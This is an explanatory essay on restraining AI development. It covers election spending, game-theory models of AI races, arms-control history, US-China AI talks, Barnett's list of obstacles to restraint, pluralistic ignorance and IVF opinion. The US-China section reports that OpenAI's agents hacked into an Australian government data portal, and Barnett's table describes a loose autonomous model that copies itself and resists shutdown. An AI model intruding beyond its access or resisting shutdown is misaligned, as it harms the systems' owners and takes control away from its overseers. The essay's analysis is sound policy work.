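The 2026 midterm results don't clearly show that public opposition to AI defeated the industry's spending. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress, but Republicans were losing nationwide for other reasons too. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts nine defeats for the industries' side in the first twelve competitive races decided, but that total includes the crypto industry, whose main super PAC spent more than both AI networks combined.

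The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democratic congressman in California, is harder to attribute to the swing against Republicans. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that opposes candidates close to the AI industry, spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 for the challenger who beat him. But one race isn't enough to show that the money decided the result.

The main purpose of such money may be to deter lawmakers from regulating AI, an effect that election results don't measure. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into leaving AI alone, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A legislator might drop a bill because she remembers what happened to Bores. After November, she can also remember that Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a co-author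 of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

### Who paid for the majority's side

Olson's argument implies that the companies would outspend the public by a wide margin, yet the network for stricter rules spent more than its rival. The public had still not overcome its free-rider problem, because the money came from a few wealthy donors with strong views. Public First's $63 million comes to less than 40 cents for each American adult who thinks AI is developing too fast, but most of those adults gave nothing.

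That gives the donors a lot of influence over what the majority's side asks for. According to NDTV Profit, both networks promote AI and rely largely on technology money, and Anthropic builds some of the most capable models. Voters could choose between candidates whose backers wanted light rules or strict ones, but neither network offered the conditional halt that most adults supported in the Future of Life Institute's poll.

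The candidates who won still have to pass a law. The Democrats' new majority needs President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Without either, AI companies can carry on as before.

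## Why do rival firms and countries keep building?

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for AI to develop more slowly, and both companies kept developing it. The two leaders may have been insincere, but a developer can also sincerely want a slower pace and still race if slowing down alone would only give a rival the lead. Whether rivals can stop together depends on what each would do if it were sure the others had stopped.

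### Two games

Grace sets out two possibilities with invented numbers. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to build a technology. Building lowers the builder's payoff by 1, and a rival who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

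Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to build a technology or hold back. If B holds back, A gains 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and B is in the same position. Both build and lose 1, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust doesn't solve it, because A still gains by building even if A is certain that B will keep a promise to hold back.

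Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 10, and that otherwise the first game's rules apply. A lone builder is equally likely to lose or gain 10 and spends 1 to build, so its expected payoff is −1.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Here A does best by copying B. This is an *assurance game*, in which each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 80 percent likely to do the same, so two rivals who both want to stop may still race because neither trusts the other enough.

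With these payoffs, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent and an assurance game if it is between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, neither side would build even if the other did. Grace notes that human extinction would be a loss far greater than ten times the price of the research. If each side loses 100 in a disaster instead of 10, the assurance game begins at just over 8 percent.

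Each side's choice depends on how likely it believes disaster is. If A fears disaster and B is a sceptic, B will build regardless of what A does, and A, knowing this, will build too.

### Penalties and verification

A treaty can turn the first game into the second even if the technology is perfectly safe. Suppose A and B agree to hold back, and a side that cheats while the other complies faces a penalty of 15 if caught. If inspectors catch 80 percent of cheats, the expected penalty is 12, and cheating is worth 9 − 12, or −3. Each side then prefers to comply as long as the other does. If inspectors catch only half, cheating still gains 1.5 on average, and the treaty fails. The break-even detection rate is 60 percent.

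Verification can also work without a penalty if it gives the other side time to respond. If B finds out early that A is building, B builds too, and A gets −1 instead of 9. Cheating then benefits A on average only if the chance of early discovery is below 90 percent. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for years.

Rival firms in the same country can stop building more easily than rival countries can, because their government can fine every firm that builds. If the expected fine is 12, a firm does best by holding back, whatever its rival does. *We Should Slow Down*, a blog post advocating slower AI development, argues that only government can slow the leading companies, because they face market competition and must repay debts. Countries have no government above them to impose such a fine.

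### How rivals affect safety

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which every team must compete and chooses only how careful to be. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its machine will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins.

Suppose each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and everyone knows that the leader's skill is 0.3 above the second team's. The second team could drop all its precautions, so the leader can raise its safety level only to 0.3 and still win, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the teams thought a rival's safe machine was half as good as their own, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6 and still win, because the second team would rather lose to a fairly safe machine than win with a very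 dangerous one.

If skill varies randomly between 0 and 1 and each team again sees a rival's victory as a disaster, the model gives these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including their own | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's skill | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are then usually closer together. Letting teams see each other's progress also adds danger, because a leader who sees a rival close behind gives up almost all its precautions to stay in front.

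This is a weaker objection to verification than it seems, because inspectors report whether a rival is keeping an agreement, which can help both sides stop. By contrast, a company that learns from a test score that its rival is two weeks behind has a reason to hurry. The model also assumes that one winner takes everything, which may not be true of AI, where several companies sell models of similar ability.

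Grace modeled a version of the AI race in which safety work also helps rivals. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the other side spends everything on speed. A player's best choice is still to spend everything on safety, which guarantees losing the race but brings the winner halfway to full safety. She thinks her models probably aren't very good, and concludes only that the case for racing is much less obvious than people assume.

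### The unilateralist's curse

Sometimes a single developer's decision to build a technology affects everyone. Suppose ten laboratories could each build it, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of going ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone, and its optimism may come from misjudging the danger.

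The calculation assumes that the laboratories decide independently. If they all relied on the same evidence and always decided alike, the chance would be 10 percent. AI companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their true figure is probably somewhere between the two. The chance also depends on the number of developers, and with three independent laboratories it is 27 percent. He Jiankui needed only a small team to break the norm against heritable gene editing.

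### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her freeze had to be mutual and verifiable, as it would in an assurance game, where each side prefers to stop but will do so only if it trusts the other to stop too. About 70 percent of Americans supported the idea in polls. Up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982, and that November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that held votes on them. But when pollsters described a freeze on which either side could cheat without being caught, most people opposed it.

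Congress did much less than the campaign asked. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. In May 1983 it passed a nonbinding one by 278 to 149, but later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate voted against the freeze in October. President Reagan, who said a freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage, won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported the freeze.

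Arms control followed anyway, in a different form. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the kind that Dutch people had sent millions of postcards to oppose. The Netherlands never received its share of those missiles. Each country let the other's inspectors visit its missile bases and keep permanent watch outside one of its factories. The START treaty of 1991, which cut long-range weapons, also allowed inspections.

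Historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves. Reagan softened his language about nuclear war at the campaign's height, but the two countries signed no treaty until after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Both kept building weapons in the meantime. The campaign probably made it easier for an American president to sign a treaty, but it could not make Soviet leaders willing to sign one.

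The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union doesn't fit a pure prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would have gained by keeping its missiles whatever the other did. Once each could check on the other, both preferred to give up these missiles, though this was easier because both still had long-range ones. The treaty lasted 31 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

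### What AI companies and governments do

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that only a law could make every company comply with limits on the pace of AI. He wants companies to assess risks before each new training run, and regulators to be able to ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. Hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

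A company would ask for such a law whether it was in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both it would rather see everyone hold back than everyone build. The two can be told apart only by seeing whether a company stops once it is sure its rivals have, as it would in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. No AI company has yet been in that position. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks is weak evidence that it would stop if its rivals did, because the delay is short and smaller research projects continued.

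Rivalry with China limits how much of a slowdown the companies say they will accept. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, Chinese projects will overtake them. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the fear of losing to China will make any lead feel unsafe.

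ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work, for instance by training their models on the outputs of American models. If so, slowing American development would slow Chinese development too. If A held back while B built, A would then lose much less than 10, because B's progress depends partly on A's. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, so the United States may not need an agreement with China before it regulates. This argument is strongest for a short slowdown, because Chinese developers who caught up would have nobody left to follow and might take the lead.

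Trump describes the contest as something close to the first game. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters in November, using his administration's name for AI, short for "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He also said that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, both wanted moderate safety regulations. Three days before they met in Shenzhen, his government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

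Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to China's official news agency, Xi told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. But Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports that Chinese experts described both the American calls to slow AI and the calls not to stop it as ways of containing China. Sputnik is Russian state media and was relaying a Chinese state newspaper, so this is better evidence of what the Chinese government lets people say than of what its leaders believe.

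The US and Chinese governments are behaving as players in a prisoner's dilemma would, but players in an assurance game who don't trust each other would behave the same way. Their behavior therefore doesn't prove that they would reject a mutual slowdown they could verify. Grace points out that if the United States really would slow down if not for China, China could propose that both do so.

### Where the talks stand

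Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, in Washington, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the American one uses the term "super intelligence". When American officials proposed an incident alert system earlier in September, they kept chip export controls out of it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

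The planned US-China AI incident channel could prevent an accident from becoming a conflict. OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government data portal in 2026. One researcher points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that if they had entered a Chinese portal, it is unclear how Washington would have convinced Beijing that the intrusion was not deliberate. The technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. The channel might also fail when it is most needed. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

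US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither side put this in a written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. It adds that Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

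By early December, the two countries had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but had announced no limit on how fast or how far their companies may develop AI. The presidents expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

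### Does restraint get harder with time?

Governments that don't want to restrain AI today may want to later, but Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that they may have lost the ability by then. He works at MIRI, an institute that wants an international halt to advanced AI. He assumes that governments would ban training runs above a set computing limit, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that undermines the limit, and let other countries verify compliance. He lists 15 developments that would make this system harder to run and rates how far governments could reverse each one.

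| Area | Development | Why restraint gets harder | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips spread | Inspectors can't find smuggled, stockpiled or military chips | With difficulty |
| Hardware | Chip production spreads | There are more factories to watch | With difficulty |
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitors | Rivals stop trusting the inspections | Yes |
| Training limits | Distributed training improves | Many small sites together can do one large training run | With difficulty |
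| Training limits | Algorithms improve | A dangerous model needs fewer chips | Almost impossible |
| Training limits | New methods appear | Models gain ability from new designs or from running longer, without more training | Almost impossible |
| Training limits | Research restrictions fail | Researchers find ways around the limit, perhaps in secret | With difficulty |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
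| Dangerous models | Someone releases or steals one | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | An autonomous one gets loose | It copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society depends on AI | Limits cost more and may be unpopular | With difficulty |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence | They lobby harder, perhaps with persuasive AI | Yes |
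| Politics | States refuse inspections | Rivals can't be sure of each other | Yes |
| Politics | States won't punish cheats | Nobody fears breaking the rules | Yes |
| Politics | War, or more AI powers | The United States and China can't agree, or can't bring others with them | With difficulty |

The five that Barnett thinks almost impossible to reverse all involve software or ideas, which people can copy. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards, and the largest open models are about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. He would therefore rather prevent a dangerous model from being trained than try to contain it. Not everyone who wants AI to slow down sees this danger. *We Should Slow Down* also praises companies that let anyone download their models, although nobody could undo the release if a model proved catastrophic.

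It is hard to say how quickly these changes will happen. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years. At the fast end, it would take about 28, and a limit on large data centres would not prevent it.

The weakest part of Barnett's argument is the assumption that restraint needs this particular system. A law that held companies liable for harm, or made them delay releases, would not require anyone to find every chip. He concedes that much of his analysis matters less to governments that would accept lower levels of safety. He also thinks almost any lasting restraint requires international verification, but ChinaTalk's estimates cast doubt on this, at least for a modest American slowdown. So a verified global halt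 could become impossible while milder measures remained possible.

His ratings of reversibility are also judgements, not measurements. He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are and concludes that governments should act early, but they may already have passed some of these points without knowing it. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. If existing models can already do that, governments would have to monitor their use as well as future training. The case for acting early is strongest for cheap steps that also help with milder measures, such as building tamper-resistant location trackers into new chips. Any treaty depends on being able to catch cheats, and the trackers would make that more likely.

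Barnett may also be too pessimistic about politics. He expects growing dependence on AI to make limits less popular, though he allows that job losses could make them more popular. In 2026 Americans' opposition to local data centres grew even though half of adults used chatbots. Political obstacles can also disappear quickly, as they did when Gorbachev accepted inspections. But governments that changed their minds later could not recall a dangerous model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

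## How do guesses about what others think hold people back?

In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure. Sixteen months later he fled the country. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, reports that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that many Iranians had hidden how much they disliked the regime, so nobody, including its opponents, knew how many opponents it had.

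People who object to a technology may not realize that most others do too. *Pluralistic ignorance* is when most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. An office worker who wants AI slowed, as most US adults do, may keep quiet because she assumes that her colleagues are looking forward to it. If they assume the same about her, her silence reinforces their mistake.

Unlike a fatalist, she thinks a united workforce could stop the technology, but she doubts that hers is united. Her mistake still lowers d, the change in the chance of stopping it, just as fatalism does. In the first section's example, a million workers who campaigned together would raise that chance by 20 percentage points. If she believes that only one in a hundred of them objects, she might expect those 10,000 to raise it by 0.2 points. That increase is worth $80 to her, less than the $100 cost of campaigning.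 An accurate count of her colleagues' opinions would change her mind but not a fatalist's.

### Hiding a view and misreading others

Kuran calls it *preference falsification* when people publicly state a view they do not privately hold. In his model, each person weighs how a public stand affects her reputation against the discomfort of being insincere. She ignores whether her side will win, because her own voice hardly affects the outcome.

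Suppose an engineer at an AI company privately wants the company to stop. To use invented numbers, hiding this bothers her as much as losing $30 would. Being the first to speak out would hurt her standing, which would bother her as much as losing $100, but that amount falls by $1 for every colleague who has already spoken. She will stay quiet until more than 70 others have spoken. If most of her colleagues feel the same way, the company will look united until a few people who mind hiding their views more speak up, and then it may divide very quickly.

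Pluralistic ignorance can arise without anyone lying. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Students could see that others drank but not that they had doubts. As *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises the results, students rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were, and those who felt out of step with the others over a ban on beer kegs were less willing to act on the issue and more alienated.

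Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, argue that researchers should distinguish between people hiding their views and people misreading each other, because the two lead to different kinds of change. People who have been hiding their views can reveal them as soon as it seems safe, so change tends to be sudden. People usually correct misreadings gradually, as they come across better information.

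Kuran's theory is easier to apply after an upheaval than before one. When opinion changes overnight, a historian can always say that people had been hiding their real views, even if some may have changed their minds. Ordinary Americans also have little obvious reason to hide a wish for slower AI, since most tell pollsters about it. Preference falsification is more likely inside AI companies, or in firms where enthusiasm for AI helps people get promoted.

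### A crowd of 100

Even people who judge each other's opinions correctly may wait for someone else to act. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before she will. At that number, joining starts to do her more good than harm, for instance because the police are less likely to arrest any one protester in a large crowd. His example was a riot, but he thought the model also fitted strikes, voting and migration.

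Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a protest once a certain number of others are protesting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins her, and so on until all 100 are protesting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would protest alone, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two protesters.

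A pollster could hardly tell these crowds apart. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51, and in either crowd 51 people would say they would join if 50 others already had. Yet from their behavior, an observer would probably call one crowd radical and the other content. Granovetter therefore warned that it is hazardous to infer what people want from what a group does.

Granovetter also found the same result with thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, the protest stalls at about four people, but when it is 13, almost everyone joins. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, but the more varied crowd has more people who are willing to join early.

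Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that this fragility depends on the unrealistic assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. They added some randomness, or noise, so that people sometimes join a little too early or too late. At one of the noise levels they used, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45 percent chance of joining a single protester, so a gap at threshold 1 is unlikely to hold up the crowd for long. This small amount of noise removed most of the unpredictability. The effect was stronger in larger groups, so the absence of one person is unlikely to keep a nation of millions quiet.

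But Macy and Evtushenko accept that a group can get stuck even when most of its members want to act. If everyone is willing to join in but nobody is willing to go first, nothing happens until somebody acts out of character. A poll in which 64 percent say AI is developing too fast measures how many people object, but not how many would protest if only a handful of others did. Pollsters would have to ask that separately, and people may not know whether they would join until they see others protesting.

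The model also leaves out free riding. In the model, a bigger protest always makes joining more attractive, but potential climate protesters in Germany became less likely to go when they expected higher turnout.

### What people think others would pay

The largest study of pluralistic ignorance is about climate change. The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk added four questions to the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022, which reached 129,902 people in 125 countries. Two of the questions were whether the respondent would give 1 percent of her household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 other people in her country would do so. Worldwide, 69 percent said they would, but the average guess was 43 percent. In all 125 countries, the average guess was below the share who said they would.

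Some of this 26-point gap may not be a mistake. Telling an interviewer yes doesn't commit anyone to paying, and someone who doubts that her neighbours would really pay every month may be right. In a separate American sample, people who said they would pay 1 percent gave 43 percent more to a climate charity than others did. The answers are therefore linked to real giving, but this doesn't show that 69 percent of the world would actually pay. People who are unsure may also guess near the middle of the scale, but that alone would have put the average guess between 50 and 69, not at 43.

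People who guessed higher were themselves more willing to pay. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess was associated with a 0.46-point higher probability of saying yes. If the guesses caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people's own willingness could instead have shaped their guesses, because people tend to assume that others resemble them (the *false-consensus effect*).

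That effect can occur together with pluralistic ignorance, though the two may sound like opposites. Suppose 70 percent of a public wants a technology slowed. Those who want it slowed might guess that 55 percent agree with them, while the rest might guess 35 percent. Both groups guess far too low, but each group overestimates its own side's share relative to the other group's guess.

Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber studied support for government climate policy, which is closer to the question of restraint than personal payments are. They surveyed 6,119 Americans and reported in 2022 that 66 to 80 percent supported major climate policies, depending on the policy. Respondents guessed, on average, that 37 to 43 percent of Americans did, so a typical supporter thought she was in the minority.

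### Correcting the guess

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether people act differently once they learn what others think. Their experiment involved 500 young married men in Riyadh, at a time when Saudi husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. In private, 87 percent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told half the men the true figure. Of those men, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the men who weren't told. Some months later, 16 percent of the wives of the men who were told had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other men's wives.

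The evidence on climate is more mixed. In an American experiment, Andre and his colleagues found that people gave more to a climate charity after learning how many others were trying to fight global warming. But in 2025 Sandra Geiger and her colleagues reported a study of 3,653 people in 11 countries, in which learning the truth about public opinion had almost no effect. At most, it made people slightly more willing to say what they thought.

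Learning what others plan to do, as opposed to what they think, can make people less likely to act. Before a democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and his colleagues told some students how many of their fellow students planned to go. Those who learned that more planned to go than they had guessed became less likely to march.

These results are compatible if people hold back for different reasons. A Saudi husband who worried about what his neighbours would think had less to fear once he knew they agreed with him. A student who was reluctant to give up her afternoon learned that enough others would march without her. Correcting people's guesses about what others think should therefore work best on those who fear disapproval or think they are alone, and worst on those who would rather leave the effort to others.

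### Guesses about AI

No published study appears to compare how many people want AI slowed or regulated with how many they think want this. The closest is *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey and three laboratory experiments with 247 to 309 people each. Participants underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it.

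If the wider public makes the same error, opponents of AI would think more people agree with them than actually do. But the study was about adopting AI, and someone can be keen to use it and still want its development slowed. People may well underestimate both how many others are keen to use AI and how many want it slowed. A worker who sees her colleagues using chatbots all day might conclude that they want AI to advance as fast as possible, and they might conclude the same about her. Princeton students made much the same mistake about the views of people they saw drinking.

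Existing polls give only weak evidence of pluralistic ignorance about AI. The Future of Life Institute found that nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, but half believed that developers would build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Some of that half may think other voters don't care about safeguards, while others may think voters do care but companies will ignore them. Only the first group could be suffering from pluralistic ignorance, and these two results don't show how large that group is.

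To measure how wrong people's guesses are, researchers will also have to decide what the true figure is, and that can depend on how a poll words the question. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 57 percent of voters would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one built without AI-specific rules, but 38 percent would ban it if the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. A guess that 40 percent of voters want a ban is far too low on the first wording and about right on the second.

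The guesses of people in power may matter more than those of the public. In surveys from 2012 and 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that American state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were. People who work on AI may also misjudge the public. In a podcast interview published by Wiblin, one speaker called them "completely out of touch" with how the public feels about AI. That is only an anecdote, but a legislator or executive who relies on such people will hear little of the opposition.

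*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) offers a rival explanation for why so few people have acted on warnings about AI. It argues that people avoid reminders of their own death, so talk of extinction puts them off. If that is the main reason, telling people how many others are worried would not help much.

### Expecting others to come round

An opponent of a technology may also do too little because she expects the public to agree with her eventually. *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (Rogers, Moore and Norton, 2017) asked 254 Americans for their views on nine subjects, from abortion to soft drinks, and how they expected other people's views to change. On every subject, people tended to expect opinion to move their way. Of those who wanted easier access to abortion, 91 percent predicted that more Americans would want it in 20 years, compared with 47 percent of those who wanted access made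 harder.

This belief can exist alongside pluralistic ignorance. Someone may think that most people disagree with her about AI today but will agree in ten years. She then has two reasons to wait, because acting seems hopeless now and unnecessary later.

To see whether optimism reduces effort, Rogers and his colleagues worked with the Democratic Governors Association on a fundraising campaign in June 2014. The association emailed 660,542 addresses to raise money for Charlie Crist, the Democratic candidate for governor of Florida. Half of the emails, chosen at random, cited a poll that had the Democrats leading 44 to 40, and the other half cited one that had them trailing 41 to 42.

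| Email | Addresses | Donors | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 330,302 | 145 | $2,954.50 |
| Losing | 330,240 | 196 | $4,413.00 |

About a third more people donated when the email said that Crist was losing. That difference is unlikely to be chance. The difference in money is less certain, and it came from people who had donated before. Crist lost the election by about one percentage point.

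The experiment is weaker evidence about the belief in a favourable future than its place in the paper suggests. The emails changed people's beliefs about a candidate's position in the polls, not whether they expected other voters to change their minds. An opponent of AI who expects the public to come to agree with her is forecasting opinion over years, and that forecast may affect her less than a poll about an election in November.

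She may also doubt that the government will follow public opinion. In another study, Rogers and his colleagues compared policies that people thought responded to public opinion, such as marijuana laws, with policies that people thought did not, such as military spending. Among those who expected opinion to move their way, 96 percent expected the responsive policies to follow, but only 57 percent expected the others to. Many Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI well, so the hope that others will come to agree with them probably gives them little reason to relax.

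### Technologies that do not exist yet

Most of this evidence comes from subjects that people have known about for years. Climate change has been in the news for decades, so a survey can compare fairly settled opinions with people's guesses about them. But many people have hardly thought about a technology that nobody has built. If a campaign tells them that most of the public opposes it, some may immediately adopt that opinion, in which case the campaign is persuading them rather than correcting a mistaken guess. They may drop the opinion just as easily when they hear a good argument for the technology.

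Opinion about a new technology can also change faster than people's guesses about it. Opposition to local data centres rose so quickly in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys that a correct guess in March would have been well out of date by July, even if everyone had been open about their views. Pluralistic ignorance may therefore be especially common just after a public turns against a technology.

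The election experiment probably applies less well to superintelligence than the climate surveys do. Crist's supporters knew the date of the vote, and both emails described a close race that a little more money might decide. An opponent of superintelligence has no such date, and she may think her side is far behind. Rogers and his colleagues did not test an email about a hopeless race. The model in the first section suggests that such an email would have raised less money than either of the two they tested, because d is small when a side is almost certain to lose. Telling people they are losing may therefore bring a campaign more help if the contest looks close, but make people fatalistic if it doesn't.

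Waiting for others to change their minds is also riskier with a technology that nobody can withdraw once it is released than with marijuana laws, which Congress can still change even if it acts ten years late.

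## Is it always a failure when an unwanted technology goes ahead?

People who oppose a technology sometimes change their minds. In 1969, according to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, a majority of Americans told the pollster Harris that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". The technique was in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in a woman's womb. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England in July 1978. By her 25th birthday, more than a million others had been born through IVF, according to Kiefer's *Gallup Brain* (2003). None of these people would have been born if the majority of 1969 had stopped the research for good. A society that overrides what most people want is not always making a mistake.

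### How opinion on IVF changed

Within two weeks of the first IVF birth, Gallup described the procedure to American adults and asked whether they opposed it as "not natural" or favoured it because it let couples have children they otherwise couldn't. Sixty percent were in favour and 27 percent against, according to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a collection of papers for the US government. Most Americans still approve of IVF. In 2024, 82 percent told Gallup that it was morally acceptable, Baptist News Global reports, and 62 percent wanted to protect access to it, according to AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024).

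It is less clear that a hostile majority changed its mind about IVF. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* says the public approved of IVF from the start, and accuses commentators of rewriting history to suggest that people will get used to cloning and designer babies too. The 1969 and 1978 polls can't settle this, because they asked different questions, and someone may think a procedure defies God's will without wanting to forbid it. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972) told Congress that the loudest critics of such research were scientists, ethicists and philosophers, and that the general public had not yet objected in a concerted way. IVF may be a better example of experts misjudging a technology than of a majority doing so.

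In a second poll from August 1978, Harris interviewed 1,501 American women, of whom 52 percent approved of IVF and 24 percent disapproved. But 63 percent would have prohibited it until further tests showed its effect on birth defects. At least 15 percent of the women must have held both views, so a government that followed the majority on each question would have approved of IVF and halted it. Gallup also claimed that most Americans would approve of federal funding for IVF research, though its published questions didn't cover funding. Harris did ask about funding, and women opposed it by 50 percent to 42.

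### Who gains from restraint?

Objectors may be protecting themselves rather than the public. Calestous Juma gives an example in the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?*, a summary of his book. For nearly 400 years, Ottoman rulers opposed printing the Koran, which would have weakened religious leaders' authority. They relented slowly, once print seemed to strengthen the rulers' own power.

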